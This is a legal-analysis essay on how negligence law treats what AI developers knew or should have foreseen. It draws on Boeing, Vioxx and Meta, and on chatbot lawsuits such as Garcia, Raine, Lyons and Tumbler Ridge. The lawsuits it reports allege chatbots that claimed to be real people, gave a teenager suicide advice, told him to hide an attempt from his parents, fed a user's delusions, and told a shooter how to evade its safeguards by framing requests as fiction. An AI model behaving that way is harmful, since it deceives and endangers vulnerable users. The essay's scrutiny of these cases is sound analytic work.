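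The legal outcome does little to clarify when an assumption becomes negligent. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the regulator about MCAS. That charge concerned concealment rather than negligence. Later that year Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in Ethiopia, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages, so juries only had to decide the amount of compensation.

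Still, the case is useful for examining AI forecasts, which often depend on what people will do. Alder might rate an attack on bedside monitors as minor on the assumption that nurses would notice a dark screen within a minute. In the patient's case, they did not notice in time. If Alder had never timed nurses on a busy ward during a network failure, with every other system also down, its rating would have the same weakness as Boeing's. A plan that relies on a moderator reading a flagged conversation within an hour needs the same kind of test.

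### Social media and the companies' own research

Social-media companies are more like AI developers than drug or aircraft makers are, because they provide constantly changing software to very many people and do their own research on those users. States and thousands of families and school districts have sued them, alleging that features such as endless scrolling and frequent notifications harm children. The plaintiffs mostly challenge the apps' design, because federal law protects companies from most liability for what their users post.

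In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit mental health by connecting people. Six months later the Wall Street Journal published internal Meta research suggesting that Instagram harmed some teenagers, including a 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had body image issues, and that on most of the other issues in the survey, more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

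Plaintiffs later alleged that Meta had stronger evidence. According to a court filing that became public in November 2025, a 2020 project called Mercury found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and Meta then ended the research. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed, since people who expected to feel better without Facebook might report that they did. That criticism is fair, but as with Merck and naproxen, the company could have tested it with a better study, and the plaintiffs complain that Meta chose not to.

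In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said that using Instagram and YouTube since childhood had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. That was a consumer protection case, so the state did not have to prove that Meta had failed to take reasonable care. Meta also settled with state attorneys general in August 2026, but a settlement does not establish what a company should have known.

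The internal research helped the plaintiffs in Los Angeles argue that the companies had known of the danger and carried on, which bears on both negligence and punitive damages. It is weaker evidence that an app harmed a particular person. A survey in which a third of some group blame Instagram for feeling worse does not show what would have happened to this plaintiff without it, and Meta argued that her troubles had other causes. Her lawyers needed medical witnesses and her own history to show what had caused them.

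Even a flawed study can give a company notice of a danger. Meta's objections to the Mercury study challenge the evidence that Facebook makes people depressed, but they are a weaker response to the claim that Meta should have found out whether it does.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

The comparison with drugs is weakest on testing before sale, where it looks most attractive. Merck had to test Vioxx on thousands of people before selling it, while an AI developer mostly chooses its own tests. Ramakrishnan describes advance regulation of the general-purpose models behind today's AI systems as "anemic". This harms both sides in a lawsuit. The patient may have no trial results to show a jury, and Alder can't say that a regulator examined its evidence and approved the model.

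Drug trials also have fixed endpoints, which are the events researchers decide in advance to count. In VIGOR, Bombardier and colleagues listed exactly what would count as a stomach event, and a committee that didn't know who had taken which drug checked each one. Their plan included no separate analysis of heart attacks, which became the subject of the long argument over the trial. Most harms from AI also have no analysis planned in advance. Unless Alder has decided beforehand what counts as serious help with an attack, its staff can look at a worrying answer from the model and decide that it doesn't count.

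A drug also stays the same, whereas AI developers change their models, safeguards and tools every few months. A Vioxx tablet from 2004 contained the same chemical as one from 1999, so researchers could combine trials from different years, and by the end of 2001 they had 64 heart attacks among more than 21,000 patients to study. Changes to an AI system matter most when testing for rare harms. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 uses in a row without it. If Alder alters the model after 1,000, the earlier results may no longer apply. Boeing faced a partly similar problem with the 737 MAX when it made MCAS stronger during development and had to decide how much of its earlier assessment still held.

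Exposure is much easier to measure for a drug than for an AI model. The VIGOR researchers knew that patients had taken Vioxx for about 2,700 person-years, so they could turn 20 heart attacks into a rate. Alder knows how many people use its model but not how many of them want to attack a hospital, and it won't hear about every attack. Attackers, unlike blood clots, also change their methods when one stops working, so even a carefully measured rate from this year may be a poor guide to next year's.

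These differences make it harder to say what an AI developer's forecast should have been, but some take away its excuses. Merck needed thousands of patients and years of waiting to find out whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Alder can run the same test a thousand times overnight, record every conversation and change the model the next day. If it explains away a bad result without checking, it can't argue, as Merck could, that checking would have taken years.

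## How have AI lawsuits dealt with what developers knew?

None of the main lawsuits against chatbot developers appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, so no jury has decided in these cases what a developer should have foreseen. The most detailed ruling came on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case before the parties have exchanged evidence. At this stage, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would be enough for the plaintiff to win. When the judge writes that a company knew of a danger, she means only that the plaintiff has alleged that it did.

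| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What the company acknowledges | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* (suicide) | Google's staff had warned about the technology before the app existed | Nothing public; the companies settled | Most of the claims could go ahead |
| *Raine* (suicide) | OpenAI rushed its safety tests, and the death was predictable | ChatGPT told the boy to seek help over 100 times | Nothing on duty, defect or causation by early 2026 |
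| *Lyons* (killing and suicide) | ChatGPT fed a man's delusions | Nothing reported | The case need not wait for related state lawsuits |
| Tumbler Ridge (shooting) | Two employees advised calling the police | OpenAI banned the account and did not call them | Most of the chat logs must become public |
| Florida State University (shooting) | ChatGPT encouraged the shooter | Nothing reported | No ruling reported |
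| Eight state lawsuits | OpenAI failed to disclose known risks | Nothing reported | No ruling reported |

### Google's warnings and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people and celebrities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the founders, then Google engineers, wanted to release an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. The founders left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later.

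If this is true, the founders knew about the refusal, because Google was refusing them. The warning was moderately strong. It concerned a different model and did not mention suicide, but it identified the mechanism that Garcia blamed for her son's death. She alleges in her complaint that many of the app's characters insisted they were real people, and that Sewell was too young to understand that the character he loved was not real. A developer who took the warning seriously could have programmed the characters to admit they were software.

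In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to decide whether the companies owed Sewell a duty of care. In Florida, people ordinarily have no duty to prevent a suicide unless they have taken custody of the person. Garcia argued that the company's control over the app could substitute for custody, but she cited no authority. Conway relied instead on a broader Florida rule, under which anyone whose conduct creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" of harming others owes a duty if they can control that risk. She found the complaint "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew of the app's inherent risks, and held that releasing it had created a foreseeable risk.

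Conway considered the broad category of danger, as Abungu wants courts to do for AI agents, and did not ask whether anyone could have predicted that a character from *Game of Thrones* would encourage a boy to "come home" to her. Her ruling leaves some doubt about how the law applies to a developer that has received no warnings. The Florida rule requires only that the risk be foreseeable, but Conway supported her conclusion with allegations that the defendants had actually foreseen it. A developer with no such history would argue that its case is different, and a plaintiff would reply that being unaware of a foreseeable risk has never been a defence.

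Garcia also alleged that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing, which is harder to prove because it requires actual knowledge. Conway noted that even recklessness in failing to find out is not enough. Garcia alleged that Google's internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects and that several employees had studied the dangers to users. Conway held that these allegations went further than ignored "red flags" and could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. At trial, Garcia would still have needed evidence that Google knew LaMDA's defects were also present in the product Character.AI later built.

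Two other parts of the ruling affect what plaintiffs have to prove. Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also rejected the argument that Garcia could sue over a missing warning only if she showed a history of reading warnings. At that stage, it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger.

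The case ended before anyone tested these allegations. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms the court documents did not disclose. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen the case.

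No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges need not follow it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggested soon after the ruling that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". That is a fair warning about how these lawsuits will end, but an early win still helps plaintiffs because a company that has lost a motion to dismiss usually has to hand over its internal documents, and it may prefer to settle.

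### Raine and the defence that the model passed its tests

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that over several months ChatGPT gave Adam detailed advice on suicide, helped him write a note and told him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt. The complaint calls his death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of design choices.

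The family's main allegation about forecasting concerns the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. His father told a US Senate committee that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into one week to beat a competing Google product to market (Raine, 2025). He was relying on press reports, so the family will need OpenAI's records or its former employees to prove this. They will also have to show what longer testing would have revealed, since a week spent simulating long conversations with distressed teenagers could be more useful than three months of testing single questions.

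OpenAI answered the Raine family's lawsuit in November 2025. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports its argument that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also blamed "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other kinds of misuse, according to an NBC report that LexisNexis quotes. The company has reportedly said that GPT-4o passed its tests before release.

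OpenAI is therefore using its own forecast as a defence. On its account, it tested the model, the results were good, and the death resulted from a use that nobody could have predicted. This is the argument Alder would make about its 0.1%, and its strength depends on what the tests covered. Suppose a safeguard responds properly to 99% of dangerous messages when testers try them one at a time. A user who sends 300 such messages over several months has a

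1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

chance of getting at least one bad response, even if the safeguard works as well on the last day as on the first. It may not. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A reasonable developer would have wanted to know that before release, and the plaintiffs will want to know when OpenAI learned it.

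OpenAI's argument that the use was unforeseeable is weak if it means that OpenAI could not have foreseen suicidal users. OpenAI must have expected some, because it had trained ChatGPT to refer them to crisis services. The argument is stronger if it means that nobody could have foreseen how the safeguards would fail. Even that may not be enough, because whether the type of harm was foreseeable matters more than whether anyone could have foreseen how it would happen.

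Both sides can also cite the hundred referrals, OpenAI as evidence that the safeguard worked and the family as evidence that the system detected the danger each time and continued the conversation. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the complaint alleges that OpenAI could already shut down conversations that crossed danger thresholds, and that it blocked requests for copyrighted material more aggressively than it responded to signs of suicide. If so, the extra precaution would have added little burden, and under the Hand formula OpenAI would have needed to forecast an extremely low risk of harm to justify leaving it out.

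OpenAI's employees may not have read any of Adam's messages before he died. The law imputes to a company what its employees learn, but a chatbot is not an employee, so the family would have trouble proving actual knowledge from the chatbot's referrals alone. They could still argue constructive knowledge, on the grounds that a company whose software detects a suicidal teenager a hundred times should perhaps have arranged for a person to be told.

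OpenAI (2025) says its response to the lawsuit includes "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life circumstances. Those facts bear mainly on causation, because OpenAI can argue that he might have died anyway. They help OpenAI less on foreseeability, since a product with hundreds of millions of users will reach some people who are already in danger.

The family can avoid part of this dispute by relying on strict product liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family argues ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI's forecast matters much less under that test.

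### Twelve coordinated cases, and one in federal court

The Raine lawsuit is now part of a larger California proceeding, JCCP 5431. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Murphy's February 2026 order also paused the cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until the courts assigned that judge. The pause postponed any decision on whether OpenAI owed these plaintiffs a duty. A review by lawyers on Mondaq in early 2026 noted that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation.

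The original request to consolidate covered eight of the twelve ChatGPT product liability cases. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four include claims of negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness. If that claim succeeds, the plaintiff may not need to prove what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, because the legislature has already decided that the conduct was too risky.

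Coordination should make it cheaper to find out what OpenAI knew, since the plaintiffs can share documents and witnesses. The answer will still vary among the twelve cases, because OpenAI's knowledge changed over time. In its May 2025 account of the excessively flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged a possible danger to users' mental health. A plaintiff whose relative died that August can use the account to show that OpenAI had already been warned, but Adam Raine's family can't, because he died in April.

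*Lyons v. OpenAI* is such a case. On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut, after hundreds of hours of conversation with GPT-4o. His estate alleges that the chatbot reinforced his belief that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. Her estate's state-court suit is one of the twelve coordinated cases. His estate sued in federal court.

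OpenAI asked for the federal case to be dismissed or paused in favour of the state one, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he said a claim for failure to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew about. OpenAI might have known that ChatGPT could encourage people to harm themselves but not that it could encourage them to harm others, or the reverse.

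Seeborg was deciding only whether two lawsuits overlapped, so he made no finding about what OpenAI knew. He still took a narrower approach than Conway, who treated a chatbot's "inherent risks" as one category. The difference may be reasonable, because the two judges were answering different questions. A broad category of danger is enough to show that a company should take some care, but the company has to know roughly what might go wrong before it can write a useful warning. The plaintiffs will probably argue that one design choice, making the chatbot agree with its users, created both risks.

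### Tumbler Ridge: a forecast about one person

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia: her mother, her younger brother, five students and an educational assistant. She then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but she opened another account and kept using the chatbot.

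Victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the province have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counted 41 lawsuits in November. The plaintiffs allege that two employees read the first account, thought there was a credible danger that Van Rootselaar would seriously injure someone, and advised the company to alert the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying the police.

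OpenAI's decision depended on how likely it thought this user was to hurt someone, and how likely that had to be before it would call the police. Either judgment could have been unreasonable. The plaintiffs can attack the risk estimate if managers rated the risk lower than the reviewers did without any new information, or the company's policy if everyone agreed on the risk but the policy required near certainty.

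The Hand formula gives a rough idea of where the threshold should be. Suppose a report to the police costs $20,000 on average, including officers' time and the harm to people who turn out to be innocent. A mass shooting does $100 million of harm, and a report has a 25% chance of preventing one. The report is worth making if the chance of a shooting is above

$20,000 / (25% × $100 million) = 0.08%

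or about one in 1,250. A company that waited for a 10% chance would be using a threshold over a hundred times too high. But the result depends heavily on the cost of false alarms. If the average report did $500,000 of harm, because armed officers sometimes frighten or shoot innocent people, the break-even probability would be 2%.

The ban does not show that OpenAI thought the risk was high enough to call the police. Banning a user loses the company one customer, so it can be sensible at a much lower risk. This ban also did little to protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge, and it removed an account that OpenAI's staff already knew to watch.

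OpenAI's records of similar cases would be the best evidence of whether its forecast was reasonable. Suppose its reviewers recommended reporting 2,000 users to the police each year, and one of those users later killed someone. The risk for each user was about 0.05%, and ignoring the recommendation might have been defensible. If they recommended reporting only 20, the risk was 5%, and OpenAI would have had no good reason to do nothing. A court should also ask whether managers ever overruled reviewers who wanted to leave a user alone. If managers overruled only reviewers who wanted to call the police, the process was biased in the same way as Alder's.

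The plaintiffs must also address the eight months between the ban and the attack. If OpenAI's threshold required imminent danger, its judgement in June may have been correct. But OpenAI could infer little about the risk in February from a judgement that no attack was imminent in June. The second account gave OpenAI more chances to reconsider, if reasonable monitoring would have connected it to the first.

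Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The letter confirms that OpenAI did not call the police, which the company doesn't dispute. It is much weaker evidence that the decision was careless in June 2025, because Altman wrote it knowing what had happened. A British Columbia statute stops courts there from treating an apology as proof of fault, but the U.S. federal rules of evidence have no equivalent.

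### Did OpenAI owe the people of Tumbler Ridge anything?

In September, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the lawsuits on three main grounds, including that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The families replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was in California, and that the province's rules on wrongful death would leave some of them with little compensation. The province itself sued in California later that month over OpenAI's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

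In November OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, had relied on *Tarasoff*, the California case about therapists and dangerous patients. He said ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. McIntyre quotes OpenAI's reply that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

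That reply is correct but doesn't fully answer Stacey, who is asking the court to extend the rule. California made therapists responsible partly because of their relationship with the patient, and a person may tell a chatbot things she would tell no one else. But a therapist has a few dozen patients and the training to assess them, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. Stacey may also have to show that the chats pointed to identifiable victims, as *Tarasoff* claims usually require.

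The plaintiffs can also make an argument that does not depend on *Tarasoff*. If ChatGPT helped or encouraged Van Rootselaar, OpenAI contributed to the danger and was more than a bystander. The magazine Mother Jones has reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had made, advised her on improving it, and told her she could get around its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fiction. If the chat logs confirm this, OpenAI's forecast about its safeguards before it released the model may matter more than its staff's forecast about her.

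On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of those logs secret and ordered most of their contents released on 8 December, excluding passages about weapons and explosives. She said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health (The Canadian Press). Her ruling concerned public access to court records and did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty or had been careless.

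The logs will contain what Van Rootselaar wrote, but not necessarily how OpenAI assessed it. Records of the reviewers' recommendation and the managers' reasons for rejecting it would be more useful for establishing that assessment. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has been seeking documents about the shooting for a separate investigation. OpenAI is challenging the order to produce them, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

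If a court applied Canadian law, it would ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the relationship between OpenAI and the victims was close enough to justify a duty of care. The Supreme Court of Canada took a fairly strict view of foreseeability in *Rankin's Garage v. J.J.* (2018). Two teenagers had taken an unlocked car from a garage and crashed it, badly injuring one of them. The court held that the garage owed him no duty because the evidence showed that theft was foreseeable, but not that dangerous driving by the thief was. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will have better evidence of foreseeability if they can prove that OpenAI's reviewers predicted serious violence. They may find it harder to show a close relationship between the company and people who had never dealt with it.

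### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plan and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

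OpenAI's argument about the plan may not fit the duty question in Florida. Under the state's rule, as Conway applied it to Character.AI, duty depends on whether the company created a general risk, not whether it could have predicted a particular person's crime. The argument fits better at the breach stage, when the jury will consider what OpenAI should have done with the information it had. Unlike the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, this woman is not reported to have alleged that employees reviewed the account and recommended calling the police.

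Whether OpenAI "could not have known" also depends on how closely a reasonable company would monitor its users. Suppose people send a chatbot a billion messages a day, and an automated filter wrongly flags one in 100,000, or 10,000 a day, as a sign of planned violence. If each takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 104 reviewers working eight hours a day, who would cost around $15 million a year at $50 an hour. If their work prevented one shooting that would have caused $100 million in harm every five years, it would be worth $20 million a year, about $5 million more than it cost.

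That small difference disappears once the calculation includes the privacy lost by everyone whose messages a stranger reads. A filter also can't detect a plan that the user never mentions. The Florida plaintiff will therefore need to identify the messages that should have alarmed OpenAI. OpenAI has a good defence if the shooter asked only questions that hunters and crime novelists also ask, but a much weaker one if he described what he intended to do and its defence is that no employee read it.

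### Eight states say OpenAI misled the public

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time on it. They also allege that OpenAI misled consumers about safety and failed to adequately disclose known risks. OpenAI responded that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. Florida's attorney general had filed a similar lawsuit in June.

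These are consumer protection cases, so the states can focus on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it knew. They generally don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of many negligence claims. A sincere but mistaken forecast may also be a weaker defence, because many state laws prohibit misleading statements even if the company believed them. If Alder told customers that its model was safe while its red team could still break the safeguards, a state could sue over that statement without waiting for an attack.

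Some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. In negligence, the plaintiff must prove that the developer's forecast was unreasonably low. The states' demand would instead make the developer prove in advance that its model is safe. A court may be reluctant to order this under a law about misleading consumers, since OpenAI could correct a misleading statement without stopping its research.

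### What the courts have answered

Of these rulings, only *Garcia* directly answers a question about foreseeability. It held that releasing a chatbot can create a foreseeable risk to its users, and therefore a duty of care, at least in Florida when the plaintiff alleges that the developer had been warned. It also held that a company's internal research can support an allegation of actual knowledge. Seeborg's comment in *Lyons* suggests that courts will consider each risk separately when deciding whether a company should have warned about it, but he did not apply that approach to any evidence.

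Courts have yet to decide the questions that matter most to a developer that forecast a low risk. OpenAI's defence in *Raine* could test whether good pre-release test results show reasonable care, and how closely the tests must resemble real use. The Tumbler Ridge cases could decide whether a company may set its own threshold for calling the police, and whether it owes strangers a duty of care when one of its users seems dangerous. If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies, as OpenAI claims, some of these lawsuits could end before a court considers foreseeability. Judge Conway declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at an early stage of that case, which settled before the question was resolved.

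These cases would give Alder's patient little direct help. They all involve people who talked to a chatbot and then hurt themselves or others, not strangers injured in a cyberattack. None depends on a written estimate like Alder's 0.1%, so no court in these cases has had to decide whether a developer's estimate was too low.

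## Does liability for known risks discourage developers from looking?

Holding companies liable for risks they know about could discourage them from testing, because the results can be used as evidence against them. If Alder's red team writes down that three prompts still get past the safeguards, the patient's lawyers can show that report to a jury. Alder's managers may decide that next time they would rather not know about such failures.

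### Why ignorance can pay

The law professor Wagner (1997) argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that tort law discourages manufacturers from researching the dangers of their chemicals. She partly blamed it for the lack of any toxicity research on more than 80% of the chemicals then in commerce. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce research showing that it can cause such cancers, and usually only the manufacturer is well placed to do that research. If the manufacturer does none, it is practically immune from liability, but if it finds a danger, it gives plaintiffs the proof they lacked. Careful testing is also an unreliable defence, because some states don't recognise it and the standard is vague. A company whose testing falls slightly short can lose the defence and have its own results used against it in court.

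Wagner limited her argument mainly to harms that take years to appear, because victims of immediate injuries can usually prove the cause without the manufacturer's help. A hospital hit by a cyberattack knows within minutes that its network is down, but it may not know which AI model the attacker used, and the best evidence may be in the developer's logs.

Ramakrishnan applies the argument to AI. A developer's records can help a plaintiff prove causation and can also show that the company knew of the risk, which could expose it to punitive damages. Drug and car makers have similar worries, but regulators can punish them for failing to test. AI developers have had little regulation that would push them to test. Ramakrishnan cites Margaret Berger, who explained in 1997 why a company might rationally decide that testing and disclosure are not in its interest.

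In their legal advice, Eichen and colleagues call red teaming essential but acknowledge that companies have a reason not to document it. They say the safest way to protect legal privilege is to disclose little or nothing based on the tests to regulators or the public. A developer that follows this advice may test just as much, but outsiders will learn less.

Nobody has measured how much liability discourages testing. Pierce, in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, thinks Wagner documented the problem well but calls its size impossible to know. Chemicals might go untested even without liability, because testing costs money and bad results put off customers. Leading AI developers test their models and publish system cards, so liability has not stopped them from looking. It is more likely to affect how far they pursue a worrying result and how much of it they write down.

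### A worked example

Suppose Alder is about to release a new AI agent. There is a 20% chance that the agent has a particular hazard, and if it does, there is a 50% chance that it will cause a $100 million loss. A $1 million test would reveal the hazard, and a $15 million fix would remove it. Without the test, the expected loss is

20% × 50% × $100 million = $10 million

If Alder tests and fixes the hazard whenever it finds one, the expected cost is

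$1 million + (20% × $15 million) = $4 million

Testing is therefore worth $6 million to society, and skipping it is careless. The Hand formula does not require the developer to install the fix without testing, because that would cost $15 million, more than the expected loss.

Whether Alder would test depends on the conditions under which it has to pay for the loss. In the table, d is the probability that a court makes Alder pay if the loss occurs and Alder never ran the test.

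| Alder's choice | Expected cost if only actual knowledge counts | Expected cost if constructive knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $0 | $10 million × d |
| Test, and fix any hazard | $4 million | $4 million |
| Test, and ignore any hazard | $11 million | $11 million |

If developers are liable only for risks they actually know about, Alder saves $4 million by not testing. But negligence law also counts constructive knowledge, meaning what a developer should have known. Under that rule, testing is cheaper for Alder when d, the probability that a court detects the neglect, is above 0.4. The law's effect on testing therefore depends on how often courts detect neglect.

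Courts may not detect a failure to test very often. The victim has to trace the loss to Alder's agent, persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have run the test, and show that the test would have revealed the hazard and the fix would have prevented the loss. If each of these four steps has an independent 80% chance of success, the probability of detection, d, is 0.8^4, or about 0.41, which is barely high enough to make testing cheaper than not testing. If the chance of tracing the loss falls to 60%, d falls to about 0.31 and not testing becomes cheaper.

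Making the test cheaper would not help much, because $3 million of the $4 million is the expected cost of the fix. Even if the test were free, Alder would run it only if d was above 0.3. The fix might also mean delaying a release, which could cost far more than $15 million.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the fix always works. Suppose it fails to prevent one loss in four, leaving an expected loss of $2.5 million. If juries that read the test report always held Alder liable and doubled the award with punitive damages, testing would cost $4 million plus $5 million in expected damages, and would save money only if d exceeded 0.9. That assumption is pessimistic, because a company that found a hazard and tried to fix it usually has a good defence. Punitive damages could also encourage testing. If juries also doubled awards against companies that deliberately avoided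 finding out, not testing would cost $20 million × d, and the threshold would fall to 0.45 even on the pessimistic assumption.

Concern for reputation can also either discourage or encourage testing. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they lose. Alder might avoid a test because the result could leak, or run it because customers would never forgive a company that hadn't checked. Many safety researchers take their jobs to find dangers, and they may resign or complain publicly if managers stop them. Tests also have commercial value because they can help engineers find ordinary faults.

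Insurance also affects the decision to test. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, by Bajtelsmit and Thistle, models the decision to learn about a risk when insurance is available. If Alder's insurer charges the same premium whether or not Alder tests, Alder has less reason to test. If the insurer refuses to cover an untested agent, Alder has a strong reason to test.

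### Making the duty to test enforceable

Wagner proposed in 1997 that courts should presume causation when a manufacturer has not done minimal testing. The plaintiff would have to prove that the manufacturer had not done this testing, that her exposure to the product was normal or foreseeable, and that the product might have caused her serious harm. The manufacturer would then have to prove that the product did not cause the harm. A manufacturer that ran a full set of tests, published them and found little risk would be immune, even if later research showed that the product was dangerous. Berger made a similar proposal and, according to Pierce, would also have made managers, directors and shareholders personally liable without limit.

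In the worked example, this reform could mean that the victim only has to prove that Alder didn't run the test. With an 80% chance of proving each step, d would roughly double to 0.8, and Alder would run the test.

Pierce objects that these proposals would make most cases depend on how much testing is enough, which judges and juries are bad at deciding. He imagines a man with cancer who sues the makers of his morning coffee and orange juice. Both drinks naturally contain substances that cause cancer in animals, and neither company could prove that its product was harmless, so each would have to persuade a jury that it had tested enough. A basic laboratory test costs less than $10,000, while testing a new drug costs $231 million on one estimate that also includes research and development. A jury could therefore nearly always decide that a company should have done more testing.

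Wagner partly anticipated this objection. She wanted a national checklist so that companies would know in advance what to do, and it might require as little as one inexpensive laboratory test. A checklist suits chemicals better than AI. AISI expected its hardest cyber test to last much longer than it did, and a legal checklist for AI could be out of date before the first case under it reached trial. The presumption would also create Pierce's coffee problem, because a hospital that could not identify the attacker's model might sue every developer that had skipped an item on the list.

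Courts could instead order the missing research without presuming what it would have shown. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that liability rules should make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court could make a defendant pay for research. Lin (2010) would treat a failure to test as a public nuisance, a claim governments traditionally bring against conduct that harms the public at large, such as polluting a river. A judge would still have to specify the tests, but ordering Alder to test its agent in a simulated hospital for a week is easier than writing a checklist for the whole industry.

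### Would strict liability remove the problem?

Under strict liability, developers would have to pay for harm however careful they had been, so a victim would not have to prove what Alder should have known. Weil supports strict liability for this kind of reason, particularly for dangerous behaviour that no known precaution would have prevented. In the worked example, the victim would only have to trace the loss to Alder's agent, so d would again be 0.8.

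Economists and lawyers have disagreed about whether liability gives companies enough reason to learn about their risks. Wagner reads Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) as arguing that strict liability leads companies to learn the right amount. Wagner thinks Shavell mistakenly assumed that plaintiffs can get the evidence they need from a source other than the company. When the company is the only one that can find out whether its product caused the harm, it still benefits from not finding out.

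Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could even make this part of the problem worse. If a victim has to prove only causation, evidence of causation is more likely to make the developer liable. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers anyone could use to run a copy. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can log every conversation, but it can't see what people do with a published copy.

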